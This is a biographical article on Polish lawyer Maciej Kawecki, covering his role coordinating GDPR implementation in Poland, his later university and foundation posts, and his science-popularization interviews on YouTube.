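# Maciej Kawecki: from data protection lawyer to technology popularizer

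## How did Maciej Kawecki become a data protection lawyer?

Maciej Kawecki is a Polish lawyer who coordinated the introduction of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in Polish RODO) at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and later became a popularizer of science and technology. He now directs the Innovation Center at WSB Merito University, heads the Lem Institute, a foundation named after the writer Stanisław Lem, and makes the YouTube channel This is IT, according to the Europejski Kongres Finansowy's conference biography, *Maciej Kawecki*. The speakers' agency GSpeakers, in its own *Maciej Kawecki*, promotes him as "a preeminent voice in science communication". His career began in data protection, a technical branch of law that few people outside the profession followed until 2018.

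### The law he specialised in

Personal data is any information about a person who has been or could be identified. This includes names, as well as customer numbers and location records that can be traced to one individual. The definition is in Article 4 of the GDPR, which Feliński reprints as teaching material in *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2016/679*. Whether a person could be identified depends on the cost and time required and the technology available, so records that nobody can trace to individuals today may become personal data as tools improve.

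Poland had a data protection act long before the GDPR. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o ochronie danych osobowych* (2015) contains the consolidated text of the act of August 1997, which begins by giving everyone a right to the protection of data about them. The act implemented a 1995 EU directive. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law along common lines, so every country had a different law. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies directly to companies, public offices and citizens across the Union.

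The negotiations took four years. The European Parliament backed its version in March 2014 with 621 votes, the governments settled theirs in June 2015, and Parliament adopted the final text on 14 April 2016. In slides from December 2017 titled *Ochrona danych osobowych*, Kawecki called this the longest legislative process in the EU's history. That is an exaggeration, since the statute for a European company took from 1970 to 2001. One line of the slides also wrongly puts the start of application in 2016. According to the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Rozporządzenie 2016/679 w sprawie ochrony osób fizycznych* (2016), the regulation was in force from 24 May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018, which gave everyone who handled personal data two years to get ready.

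Under the old Polish rules, an organisation that kept a customer database normally had to register it with the supervisory authority. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, called the "controller", must work out for itself how much protection the data need and be able to prove afterwards that it did so. Article 32 requires it to consider the state of technology, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be. The article does not prescribe a fixed set of technical measures. A hospital's patient records therefore need different safeguards from a hairdresser's appointment book, and each organisation has to choose its own.

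Lawyers call this the risk-based approach. According to Kawecki's slides, the legislators wanted an act that could stay in force for decades, and a list of required technologies would have aged within a few years. The approach leaves companies uncertain. Kawecki told his audience that the authority would judge in each case whether the protection was sufficient, so a company may learn that its protection was insufficient only after an inspection or a leak. Rules of this kind create work for lawyers, including those who advise other lawyers. A month before the GDPR began to apply, Konarski, Sibiga and colleagues (2018) produced a guide to it for the Polish legal profession, *Ogólne rozporządzenie o ochronie danych (RODO)*.

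A controller must assess the consequences in writing before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must also notify the authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Public bodies, and organisations that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer.

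The fines made company boards take notice. Companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and up to half that for lesser ones.

The reform also lets people take their data from one service to another, gives them a broader right to have data erased, and allows them to object to profiling, the use of data to predict how a person will behave. Edyta Bielak-Jomaa, then head of Poland's data protection authority, described the reform's aims in her foreword to Bielak-Jomaa and Lubasz's *Polska i europejska reforma ochrony danych osobowych* (2016), a collection of essays by Polish specialists. The reform was meant to modernise protection, raise its level and give people more control over the whole course of processing.

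### Why Poland still needed new laws

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so a national parliament may not legislate again on a matter it settles unless the regulation itself allows that. Kawecki counted about 60 provisions that do. One lets a state lower the age at which a child can consent to an online service using their data, though not below 13. Another lets each state decide whether, and how far, its own public bodies can be fined. Officials in Warsaw went through the regulation article by article, and gov.pl's *Ustawa o ochronie danych osobowych* preserves their table, which has a column for marking whether each provision needed a Polish rule.

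The state also had to set up an authority with the powers the GDPR requires and give it a procedure to follow. The bill the government sent to parliament, Rząd RP's *Ustawa o ochronie danych osobowych*, accordingly describes itself in its first footnote as a law for applying the EU regulation.

The larger job was to bring other laws into line with the GDPR. Banking, health, employment and school laws all contain rules on who may collect which data, and any of them might now contradict the regulation. Bielak-Jomaa's foreword cites an estimate by the Government Legislation Centre that about 800 acts would need analysis, though not all would necessarily need changing. The size of the task explains why the ministry wanted people who already knew the GDPR well.

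Bielak-Jomaa led the office of the Inspector General for Personal Data Protection. The Polish initials, GIODO, stood for the inspector general and, in everyday use, for the office as well. GIODO kept the register of databases, supervised compliance and reported annually to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. One such report is *Sprawozdanie z działalności Generalnego Inspektora Ochrony Danych Osobowych w roku 2016* (2017). In May 2018, the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) replaced GIODO. CYBERSEC's *Mirosław Wróblewski* identifies Wróblewski, a lawyer, as UODO's president.

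### Studies and doctorate

Kawecki studied law at the Faculty of Law and Administration of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He also studied at Stockholm University and at Goethe University in Frankfurt, and graduated with distinction from the European Academy of Diplomacy. The fullest account is *Maciej Kawecki, PhD*, an undated biography from the software company SAS. *Maciej Kawecki*, from the Polish Patent Office (UPRP), lists the same schools in nearly the same words.

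The agreement between the two biographies is weaker evidence than it seems, because speakers usually supply such texts themselves and the wording here is close enough to suggest a common original. Neither biography dates the periods in Stockholm and Frankfurt or mentions a degree from either university, so he may have done anything from an exchange semester to a full course at each.

Kawecki's doctorate mattered most for what followed. SAS says he defended it in 2016 at the Jagiellonian University, on the EU reform of personal data protection. CYBERSEC's *Deputy Director of the Department of Data Management*, a 2017 conference biography, gives the same university and subject. No university or library record of the thesis has been found, and its title, supervisor and argument remain unknown. Kawecki's *Unijna oraz krajowa reforma prawa ochrony danych osobowych*, a ministry presentation from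 when the Polish bill was still being prepared, gives him the title of doctor. This is consistent with a defence in 2016 but does not prove it.

The European Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016, so Kawecki, who defended his thesis on the reform that year, must have worked on it at least partly while the text was still changing. Probably few other Polish lawyers had reason to follow the drafts that closely.

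### Practice and publications

By then he had practised for several years. According to SAS, Kawecki was a legal associate from 2011 to 2014 at Barta Litwiński, a law firm well known for data protection. Wolters Kluwer's *Poznaj naszych Ekspertów* credits one of the firm's partners with more than 160 publications, in data protection law among other fields, and with teaching at the Jagiellonian law faculty. The Commission published its proposal in January 2012, during Kawecki's first years at the firm, so he was well placed to learn about the subject early.

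Kawecki seems to have kept some tie to that circle after he left the job. Parts of his slides from December 2017 match almost word for word the slides Litwiński had used in October, including a passage on what the Commission and the national authorities still had to do. It is unclear who wrote the shared passages first, and lawyers who lecture on the same statute do share material, so some of the wording in the slides may not be Kawecki's own.

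In 2014 and 2015 he was chief executive of K&K Business and Legal Consulting. SAS describes the company's field as intellectual property in IT products, from a personal data perspective. The biography doesn't include the company's size or clients.

He then joined the supervisory authority, working at GIODO's office in 2015 and 2016. SAS calls him an expert there, while CYBERSEC says only that he "served" at the office. BeInsured's *Maciej Kawecki leaves the government* (2019), a report in the insurance trade press, gives the same years. None of the three describes his duties. The timing was good because during those two years the EU institutions agreed on the final text, and the office had to start preparing to enforce it.

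During this period, Kawecki published a chapter on whether a practising lawyer may also serve as a client's information security administrator (ABI). It appeared in the essay collection that Bielak-Jomaa edited with Dominik Lubasz. Under Polish law, an ABI monitored an organisation's compliance with the data protection act. Appointing one had been optional since January 2015, but a controller that did so and reported the appointment to GIODO no longer had to register its ordinary databases.

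Law firms could see a new service to sell. But the act placed the ABI directly under the head of the organisation, and a lawyer has to stay independent of the client. GIODO could also ask the ABI to inspect the organisation and report back, which was awkward for anyone bound by professional secrecy.

Poland has two main legal professions, the legal adviser (*radca prawny*) and the advocate (*adwokat*), and the chapter considers whether members of either could take the post. According to Teresa Wyka's introduction to the collection, the data protection act contained no express ban. The rules of the profession allowed a legal adviser to take the post if the adviser kept both internal and external independence and was also subordinate to the controller. These conditions are in tension, and Wyka does not explain how Kawecki reconciled them. She also does not say that advocates could take the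 post, probably because legal advisers may practise as employees but advocates may not, which makes subordination to a client's management much less compatible with an advocate's position.

The book is about practical law, specifically a post that the GDPR would replace with the data protection officer within two years. It also shows, independently of any speaker biography, that Kawecki was already part of the small field of Polish data protection law in 2016. Its 18 chapters include one by Paweł Litwiński and others by Konarski and Sibiga, who later led the guide for the legal profession, and its co-editor ran the authority where Kawecki was working or had just worked.

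There is little evidence about the rest of his legal writing. SAS mentions several dozen publications on the security of personal data, without listing them, and a 2017 commentary on the GDPR that he co-wrote. In Polish legal practice, a commentary interprets a statute article by article for judges and practitioners, so co-writing one of the early ones on the GDPR would have carried some weight. But SAS doesn't name the publisher or the other authors, or say which articles Kawecki explained or what he argued about them. By 2017 he had already left GIODO's office for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, where he started as an adviser to the minister.

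## What did he do at the Ministry of Digital Affairs?

Kawecki joined the ministry as a political aide to the minister, Anna Streżyńska. His slides from that period list him as an adviser in the Political Cabinet, the small staff that a Polish minister chooses personally. BeInsured dates this post to 2016–2017. According to SAS, he became deputy director of the Data Management Department in May 2017, later became director, and stayed until July 2019.

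No source gives the date of his promotion from deputy director to director. UPRP lists him as director from 2017 and omits the deputy post, but CYBERSEC's conference biography from that year lists him as deputy director, so he was not director from the start.

### What the GDPR left to national law

Kawecki prepared slides for officials in other ministries on the points that the GDPR left to national law. Article 6 lets a public office use personal data to carry out a legal duty, but a statute has to contain that duty, so each ministry had to check its own statutes. Article 17 gives people a right to have data erased, unless a law requires the office to keep the record. Article 55 bars the data protection authority from supervising the courts' judicial work, so Poland might need another body to do so.

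Kawecki's ministry would write the new data protection act. Every other ministry had to review the laws in its own field and send in proposed provisions, and any that wanted an exemption had to report it by 28 February 2017. In another presentation, *Wdrożenie do porządków prawnych państw członkowskich ogólnego rozporządzenia o ochronie danych*, Kawecki put the number of statutes to review at more than 600. He listed profiling by banks and insurers and new rules on collecting employees' data among the possible changes, and said the ministries in charge would decide. He hoped to have the act ready in the spring, but the ministry did not publish a full draft until September.

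### The dispute with GIODO

By then the ministry had fallen out with GIODO, where Kawecki had worked before. It planned to replace GIODO with UODO almost two years before the end of Edyta Bielak-Jomaa's term as inspector general. Adam Bodnar, the ombudsman, objected and compared the plan to cases in which the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on governments that cut short the term of a data protection authority's head. He also asked about a press report that the ministry had shut GIODO out of the work on the new law.

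Streżyńska (2017), in *Odpowiedź na wystąpienie Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich w sprawie unijnej reformy ochrony danych*, replied that the comparison was wrong because the GDPR obliged every state to set up an authority with much wider powers, including heavy fines. A new term would therefore begin, and nobody would be dismissed. A state could give the outgoing head a shorter first term but did not have to, and she left that decision open. She argued that the name had to change because the GDPR's data protection officer is called *inspektor* in Polish, and an "inspector general" would look like the superior of officers who are supposed to be independent.

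Streżyńska called the press report untrue and listed her staff's contacts with GIODO since November 2016. They had held meetings, translated a Dutch draft law for GIODO and, on 30 January 2017, sent it a presentation prepared for other ministries, probably Kawecki's slides. She complained that GIODO had sent no comments on the partial draft of 28 March and had not answered a request in May to estimate the new authority's costs. GIODO said it had given the minister its preliminary comments on the authority's powers and procedures and had put them on its website. Both accounts can be true, since Streżyńska's list includes a set of procedural provisions that GIODO's staff sent in January.

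Streżyńska's letter does not name Kawecki. Its file number begins with DZD, apparently the initials of the Data Management Department, so that department, where he had just become deputy director, probably prepared it. Bielak-Jomaa kept her post and became the first president of UODO.

### The act of May 2018

Wojciech Klicki's *Monitoring procesu legislacyjnego na etapie rządowym* (2018) is the most detailed outside account of the drafting. Klicki is a lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns against surveillance and had its own interest in the outcome. According to him, the ministry held open meetings with academics, churches, companies and campaigners before it published anything. It then gave 189 organisations 30 days to comment on the September draft. More than 110 organisations and citizens replied, and the ministry answered them in a 682-page table. The drafters accepted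 some of the suggestions, including some from a citizen who signed as "Kot Sejmowy" (the Sejm Cat). About 300 people came to a meeting in the Sejm on the most disputed points.

Only the first of four versions went through public consultation, however, and the later ones contained important changes.

Parliament had little time left to pass the act. Klicki (2018), in *Monitoring procesu legislacyjnego na etapie parlamentarnym*, recorded a first reading on 8 May 2018 and a final vote in the Sejm two days later, with 233 in favour, 176 against and 25 abstaining. The Senate accepted the act without amendments on 16 May and the president signed it on 22 May. Experts from Panoptykon and from Lewiatan, an employers' confederation, could not attend the Sejm committees because the speaker had restricted entry to the building. During those sessions, members of parliament tabled many amendments that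 the government had written for a different bill, and hardly anyone outside the government had a chance to discuss them.

The act took effect on 25 May, one day after its publication and the same day the GDPR began to apply, according to Dziennik Ustaw. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 10 maja 2018 r. o ochronie danych osobowych* (2018) repealed the 1997 act and set up UODO. It contains the rules for inspections, fines, certificates and claims for damages, and exempts journalism, literature and art from much of the GDPR. UODO's president decides each case in a single instance, with no appeal inside the office. This addressed one of the ministry's main complaints about the old system, that proceedings before GIODO took too long.

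The drafters wanted to lower the age at which children could consent to online services without a parent. Kawecki announced the change in his slides, and the draft of 8 February 2018 set the age at 13. The act has no such provision, so the GDPR's default age of 16 applies in Poland.

### The exemption for small firms

The most contested idea was to exempt smaller companies from parts of the GDPR. The February draft, published by Rząd RP, covered private controllers with fewer than 250 employees. They would not have had to tell customers how long they would keep the data, or that customers could demand access and complain to the authority. They also would not have had to supply copies of the data or warn people about a leak that put them at high risk. The exemption did not cover firms that passed data on to others without consent or a legal duty. The drafters evidently meant to exclude sensitive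 data as well, but the sentence on that point is incomplete.

An earlier proposal would also have freed these firms from telling people why they were collecting the data, but the ministry withdrew that part after protests, according to *Poland's proposed GDPR exemptions spark outrage* from IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals.

In its defence, the ministry argued that small businesses would struggle to give customers all this information, particularly over the phone, and that lighter duties would encourage enterprise. It had also rejected requests from the minister of development for much broader exemptions, including one from the right to erasure.

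Bielak-Jomaa objected on legal grounds. Article 23 of the GDPR allows a state to restrict certain rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to an important public interest. She argued that it does not allow a state to exempt a whole class of companies from respecting those rights, and that the growth of firms with up to 250 employees could hardly justify such an exemption. Kawecki had set out the same Article 23 test for the other ministries in his slides a year earlier.

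Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon's president, doubted that firms would save anything by telling people less. She thought the state could help them more with guidelines and with their risk assessments, which take far more effort. A firm that misread the exemption might even be fined. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German MEP who had steered the GDPR through the European Parliament, warned that the European Commission would have to intervene. The lawyer Marcin Lewoszewski proposed a threshold well below 250 employees as a compromise, since companies with fewer than 250 make up a large part of Polish business.

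According to Klicki, the ministry first published a statement explaining the exemption, then dropped the exemption from the next version of the bill. The corresponding articles of the final act limit the information duties of bodies that carry out public tasks, not those of small firms. IAPP and Klicki do not mention Kawecki in connection with the exemption, so it is unclear whether he proposed, defended or opposed it.

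He has since promoted a proposal to let small firms give the GDPR information only to people who ask for it. It came from a team led by the entrepreneur Rafał Brzoska, which collected ideas for cutting red tape in 2025. In *RODO-we podchody*, Karczewska (2025), an IT auditor, finds his support surprising and holds him responsible for imposing the same detailed duties on the smallest firms as on large ones. The criticism is only partly fair, because those duties come from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which bind small firms directly, and his ministry had tried to soften them in 2018. UODO's spokesman, Karol Witowski, replied that small firms had got used to the duties, and that no business organisation had asked to change the two articles in over a year of meetings. Under the proposal, firms would also still need to have the information ready for anyone who asked. By mid-2025 the proposal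 was on hold.

### The act of 2019

The other half of the reform, the changes to existing laws, came late. The ministry had put both bills out for consultation together in September 2017. Klicki later considered this a mistake, because people commented on both bills and the ministry responded only about the main act. A version posted by Geoforum, a news site for surveyors, shows that the second bill was still a draft in May 2018. The Sejm passed it on 21 February 2019, and the changes applied from 4 May, according to Ebookpoint's *RODO 2019. Plusy i minusy zmian od 4 maja* (2019). For almost a year, offices and companies had to work with both the GDPR and older Polish laws that were not always consistent with it.

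Much of Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 21 lutego 2019 r. o zmianie niektórych ustaw* (2019) is routine. It sets when an office must give people the GDPR information, usually in the first letter in a case, and requires the same information on household waste collection forms. The gap that Article 55 left for courts comes up again in a chapter on the maritime chambers, which examine accidents at sea. The president of the regional court in Gdańsk now supervises how their appeals chamber handles personal data.

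Article 22 of the GDPR illustrates how a European rule became a Polish one. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A state may permit such decisions by law if the law also protects the person's interests. In his slides, Kawecki therefore suggested that ministries write provisions permitting profiling with suitable safeguards.

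The 2019 act did this in the statute on the employment of disabled people. A new Article 2b permits automated processing, including of health data, under several provisions on wage subsidies and refunds of insurance contributions. The person concerned can state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR specifies these three safeguards for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. It leaves the safeguards for decisions based on national law to the state, and the Polish drafters adopted the same three.

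They were less generous in the tax code, where the act lets a clearing house calculate automatically, at least once a day, how likely a business is to be using its bank accounts for tax fraud. The calculation may use biometric data and data that reveal ethnic origin, subject to conditions elsewhere in the code. The amended clause does not mention human intervention. The act also covered profiling in banking, which Kawecki had listed as a possible change, by adding a definition of it to the Banking Law.

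GSpeakers credits Kawecki with "managing the overhaul of over 160 statutes" at age 29. The number is right, since a footnote to the 2019 act lists just over 160 amended statutes, from the Labour Code to a law protecting Chopin's heritage. The 2018 act had already amended about 50, including some of the same ones. Kawecki can have been 29 for only part of the work, because he coordinated the reform for more than two years.

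"Managing" overstates his part. By his own account, the other ministries reviewed their own laws and made the decisions. The government's register named Marek Zagórski, then secretary of state at the ministry, as the person responsible for the 2018 bill, and Zagórski presented it to the Senate committee. SAS makes a smaller claim, that Kawecki coordinated the reform and "shared responsibility" for adapting Polish law. Karczewska, who has no reason to flatter him, also describes him as the reform's formal coordinator from 2017 to 2019. None of these sources credits him with writing a particular provision.

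### The "face of the GDPR"

Kawecki was better known than most officials at his level because the ministry put a lot of effort into explaining the new rules. Klicki noted that the drafters were active in the media throughout and that their main aim was to educate the public. Kawecki also gave lectures, and in his slides for one of them he listed the heaviest private-sector lobbying among the features that set the GDPR apart. In 2025 Karczewska still introduced him to readers as the face of the GDPR.

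In 2017, before the act had passed, he received a special prize for his contribution to the reform in a competition for young lawyers run by the newspaper Dziennik Gazeta Prawna and the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The newspaper ranked him 23rd among the 50 most influential lawyers in Poland in 2018 and 15th in 2019. SAS also lists a "Personality of the Year 2018" award from the Forum of Electronic Media and a 2019 Digital Shapers award in the education category from the Digital Poland Foundation.

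UPRP lists the same prize and the same two places in the ranking, but this information probably comes from the same original text, as with his education. GSpeakers instead puts him on a 2018 list of the most influential Poles, which may be a garbled reference to the ranking of lawyers.

Kawecki resigned in the summer of 2019, about three months after the sectoral changes took effect. BeInsured reported on 6 August that he was becoming dean of a private university in Warsaw and would remain available to the minister as an expert. The report gives no reason beyond the new post. Both acts were in force by then, and most of the work he had come to coordinate was finished. That may explain the timing, but no statement from him confirms it.

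## How did he move from government to universities, television and YouTube?

Kawecki became a dean at Wyższa Szkoła Bankowa (WSB) in Warsaw, now WSB Merito University, on 1 August 2019, according to BeInsured. He continued to do some legal work for a while and took over a foundation. His television and internet work seems to have come later.

### University posts

UPRP identifies Kawecki's faculty as the Faculty of Entrepreneurship and Innovation. BeInsured and SAS call him dean of the school, but in Poland a rector heads the university and a dean runs one faculty.

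That is an odd place for a specialist in data protection law. UPRP partly explains it by stating that, as a director at the ministry, he was responsible for the innovation sector as well as for the GDPR. No other biography mentions the innovation role. UPRP wrote its text when his job title already included innovation, so it may make the change of subject look smoother than it was.

He stayed dean until 2021 and then became vice-rector for innovation, one of the rector's deputies. By 2026 he was director of the Innovation Center. No source gives a date or reason for this move. Formally it is a step down, because a vice-rector belongs to the leadership of the whole university and a director runs one unit. The change may have suited him because he was also making films and videos, but that is a guess. The latest evidence for his university job is Europejski Kongres Finansowy's page for its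 June 2026 meeting. Organisers seldom correct such pages afterwards, so he could have changed posts since.

One of Kawecki's academic titles is doubtful. According to SAS, he was "Associate Professor" at the Warsaw University of Technology in the 2018–2019 academic year, while he was still at the ministry. The English term usually translates *profesor uczelni* or the older *profesor nadzwyczajny*. Those posts normally go to people with a habilitation, a degree above the doctorate that Polish scholars earn some years later. Since October 2018, the law has let universities appoint someone with only a doctorate as *profesor uczelni* if that person's achievements are significant enough.

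Kawecki had held his doctorate for two or three years and was also running a government department, and no biography mentions a habilitation. The usual post for a recent doctor is *adiunkt*, which corresponds to assistant professor, and a translator could easily have given it a higher rank by mistake. He may instead have been contracted simply to teach a course. No Polish source for the title has turned up, and the other biographies omit the post, so it is safer to say only that he seems to have taught there.

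### Leaving legal practice

He continued to work in law after he left the government. SAS introduces him as dean and as "of counsel" at Maruta Wachta, a Warsaw firm known for technology law. An "of counsel" lawyer is an experienced lawyer who advises a firm without being a partner, often part-time. The role suited a former official who knew the GDPR from his government work, since the firm's clients had to comply with it. SAS does not describe his work there or give dates.

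The firm merged with Rymarz Zdort at the beginning of 2023 to form Rymarz Zdort Maruta, according to Legal 500's profile of another lawyer, *Mr Krzysztof Sajchta*. None of Kawecki's later biographies mentions a law firm, so he had probably stopped advising by then or soon after, though he may have kept a connection that he no longer publicized.

His public speaking changed sooner. On 28 September 2020 he gave a 20-minute talk, "What should we put in a technological suitcase?", at a technology conference. The organisers' speaker page, Infoshare's *Maciej Kawecki*, quotes him as saying that people had "moved from a tech village to a tech jungle" within a few months and had brought with them the law of the jungle, under which the strongest always wins. He was presumably thinking of the pandemic, which had pushed work and school online that spring. The talk was for a general audience and dealt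 with technology rather than legislation, though the biography on the page still consisted largely of his GDPR honours.

### The Lem Institute

Infoshare also lists him as president of the Lem Institute. Its full name, Instytut Polska Przyszłości im. Stanisława Lema, means roughly "the Stanisław Lem Poland of the Future Institute". Lem (1921–2006) wrote science fiction and essays about technology. His books have sold over 45 million copies in more than 50 languages, according to Saule Technologies, a Polish solar cell company whose co-founder won one of the institute's awards. The company says the institute promotes innovations and new technologies in an accessible way.

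The institute must have existed by 2021, because Infoshare's biography lists Kawecki as its president while he was still dean. The date of the talk suggests he already headed it in September 2020. It is unclear who founded it, and whether Kawecki was a founder or took over from somebody else.

The European Economic Congress's *Maciej Kawecki* (2024) calls him chairman of the board of the foundation. "Chairman" and "president" are both translations of the Polish *prezes*. Under Polish law, a foundation's management board runs its affairs and represents it, so the post is executive rather than honorary. No source lists the institute's staff, and it is unclear how much of the daily work he does himself.

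The institute became more visible in 2021, the centenary of Lem's birth. It was a partner in competitions run by the foundation of the Polish Development Fund, a state-owned investment group. Entrants in one competition designed a mural inspired by Lem's work. Fundacja PFR's *Konkursy lemowskie Fundacji PFR i CDT* (2021) lists cash prizes and a chance for the winner to show the design at Centralny Dom Technologii, a Warsaw technology centre and the other partner. The announcement does not specify what the institute contributed, which could have ranged from money to the use of its logo.

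The same year, it gave awards to scientists and other creators whose work matters now and is likely to shape the future. Saule Technologies says the main criteria were innovation, a focus on the future and solving urgent problems. Olga Malinkiewicz, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, was among the winners. The company credits Kawecki himself with the photograph in its announcement, which suggests a fairly small operation.

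The institute's main public event is now a festival in Łódź, the Festiwal Lema – Bomba Megabitowa. *Bomba Megabitowa* ("the megabit bomb") is the title of a book of Lem's essays about the internet. The sixth edition of the festival was on 15 and 16 November 2026, so if it is annual, it also began in the centenary year. It opened with the Stanisław Lem awards for science, technology and culture. The next day's programme ranged from radar satellites and the Polish language model Bielik to the effect of algorithms on how Poles speak, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Łódź/ O bezpieczeństwie w dobie sztucznej inteligencji na Festiwalu Lema* (2026).

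That article, from the Polish Press Agency's science service, is the best evidence that Kawecki still heads the institute, because it names him as president and is independent of his speaker biographies. It also shows that he has stayed close to his former employer, the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which is one of the festival's organisers, along with the institute and EC1 Łódź, a science and culture centre. Kawecki was due to open the main day by interviewing Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, about state security in a digital world.

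Kawecki's foundation was organising the event together with his guest's ministry, so a conversation of this kind is fairly far from journalism, although Europejski Kongres Finansowy calls him a science journalist. The only clue to the institute's funding is that a ministry and a public cultural centre co-organised the festival, so public money presumably covers part of its cost. The size of that share and the source of the institute's other income are unknown.

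### The Digital EU Ambassador title

As a Digital EU Ambassador, Kawecki belongs to a network of people who write, film or talk about technology. UPRP's English text describes him as "appointed by the European Commission as the Digital EU Ambassador", which could be mistaken for a diplomatic post with one holder.

DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, runs the scheme and selects its members. The Commission's *DigitalEU Ambassadors* describes it as a project for content creators, journalists and influencers. Members get materials from the department and can exchange ideas with its communication team and policy experts, but they get no money or organisational support and have no powers. They act in a personal capacity or for their own organisation, never on behalf of the Commission.

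The members include a Finn who reviews phones and gadgets, a Sicilian local news site and a Portuguese economist with a podcast. Four are Polish, among them Tomasz Rożek, a physicist with a popular science channel, and Mateusz Chrobok, who makes videos about cybersecurity and AI. They compete directly with Kawecki for an audience, so the title puts him in respectable company but doesn't rank him above the other members.

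Kawecki is not on the May 2026 list or among the seven "friends of the programme" below it. GSpeakers gives his term as 2022 to 2024, which is consistent with his absence, but no Commission document has been found to confirm the appointment or its dates. The claim is still plausible, because the Commission could easily contradict a false one and the Polish Patent Office, a public body, has repeated it. If the scheme had the same purpose in 2022 as it has now, the Commission was by then treating the former GDPR coordinator as a communicator.

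### Television, a podcast and YouTube

UPRP's biography is also the only source for two of his first regular media jobs. He made a series of technology segments for *Dzień Dobry TVN*, the breakfast show on the private channel TVN. He also had a podcast, *Technicznie Rzecz Biorąc* ("Technically Speaking"), for the news portal Onet and the computer magazine *Komputer Świat*. These outlets already had large general audiences, which he could not have reached alone as a university dean.

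UPRP doesn't say when the television segments or the podcast began. SAS and Infoshare wrote their biographies of him while he was still dean, and neither biography mentions television or a podcast. UPRP's biography must date from 2022 or later if GSpeakers is right about the ambassador title. The media work therefore probably began, or became important enough to mention, between about 2020 and 2022. It is unclear how long the segments or the podcast ran.

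UPRP does not mention his YouTube channel, This is IT, but later biographies put it near the top. The channel was probably either new or still small when UPRP's text was written. It was well known by the end of 2024, when the public broadcaster introduced him to readers as the channel's creator. Its exact launch date has not been established. The channel gave him more independence than television, where a segment depends on an editor wanting it. He also had to find the money himself, and none of the biographies mention the channel's sponsors or the people who work on it.

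The size of the audience is also uncertain. According to GSpeakers, This is IT and his international media brand, This is the World, have together reached 1.5 million users in Poland and the United States. Reaching users is a much weaker claim than having subscribers. Because the total combines two brands, it could count the same person twice, or more often if it includes several platforms. GSpeakers does not date the figure or break it down by brand or country. Dated subscriber counts from the channel itself would resolve most of these problems, but none is available.

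Kawecki has not explained in any interview found so far why he gave up law for popularization. The closest he comes is in Krężelok's *Środowisko naukowe musi się czuć niezależne*, an interview for the public broadcaster's news site TVP.Info from around the time the science minister Dariusz Wieczorek lost his post, at the end of 2024. Marcin Krężelok asked who was to blame for the poor state of Polish science. Kawecki named the politicians and the scientific institutions, and then added the public. Politicians reflect what society expects, he said, and Polish society does not expect investment in science, which is why spending is a laughable 1% of GDP. (The figure is too low if it includes research by companies, which brought the total to about 1.5% in 2023.)

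If he is right about the politicians, getting the public interested in science is one way to change policy, and someone who had spent three years in a ministry might well decide that a YouTube channel was worth the effort, though he did not make that connection himself. The first remedy he proposed in the interview was still a legal one. He wanted to amend the act on the Polish language so that the state agency for applied research could accept grant applications in English. But he showed no wish to return to government to do it, and told Krężelok that he had not become science minister and would not want to.

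## What has he made and argued as a popularizer?

Kawecki mostly films long interviews with scientists for This is IT and its international counterpart, This is the World. He has also published a book of interviews and has recently started making documentaries. His own opinions are easiest to find in interviews where he is the guest.

### The interviews

GSpeakers says Kawecki's guests include the Nobel-winning physicist Roger Penrose, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the biochemist David Baker and the physicist Michio Kaku. The agency also says he was "among the first in history" to hold in-depth conversations with dozens of winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. That claim is hard to take seriously, because the Nobel Prize website has published interviews with new laureates for about two decades. GSpeakers does not date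 any of Kawecki's conversations or report what Hinton and LeCun told him.

Machine-made summaries of several other interviews are available on the website TubeGraph, but they need careful reading. *Professor Dawid Kielak*, for example, credits Kielak, a Polish mathematician at Oxford, with a theorem about "Grunwald motorists' groups", which do not exist. He and two colleagues proved a theorem about the automorphism groups of free groups, and the software evidently mistranscribed the Polish. The summaries also leave out Kawecki's questions, so they show which subjects came up but not how he raised them or whether he pressed his guests.

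The conversation with Kielak probably dates from early 2023, since he discusses ChatGPT as a novelty and refers to its "third version". Much of it is about his own mathematics, including a theorem about spaces that "fibre" over a circle, which means they split into slices with one dimension fewer, arranged around a loop. Kielak compares this to spacetime, which has four dimensions but is experienced as a three-dimensional space changing over time. Under his theorem, a space fibres if a certain number calculated from its algebra is zero. Mathematicians can then study the simpler slice and how it changes instead of the whole space.

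That is difficult material for a general audience, and Kielak admitted that the theorem had no obvious practical use yet. His other main result, on what he called the "symmetry of all symmetries", is already used in algorithms that generate random elements.

Kielak said that ChatGPT produced nonsense in mathematics, and he doubted that it would change the world as much as the internet had. He more or less accepted that a machine is conscious if it behaves exactly like a conscious person and says that it is conscious, a position philosophers call functionalism. He thought society would then owe the machine rights, as it has duties towards animals. He expected that copying a human brain into a machine would be possible, but perhaps only in 100 to 200 years.

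His doubts about AI and mathematics have held up poorly, because AI systems have since found proofs that mathematicians had long been looking for. But he had also told Kawecki that if machines learned to find whole proofs by themselves, mathematicians might be left mainly with choosing the problems.

According to TubeGraph's summary of a later interview, an unnamed physicist called ChatGPT "incredibly helpful" but said that language models can only combine existing knowledge. AI's new proofs have since made that view outdated as well. The physicist did not want a superhuman AI, because a machine that answered every open question would make physics "a bit sad".

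### Penrose and the limits of computers

Of Kawecki's interviews, the one with Penrose, published on This is the World on 22 February 2025, has drawn the most detailed response. Penrose argued that current AI systems calculate without knowing what they are doing. According to TubeGraph, he preferred the term "artificial cleverness" and compared the systems to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned but don't understand it.

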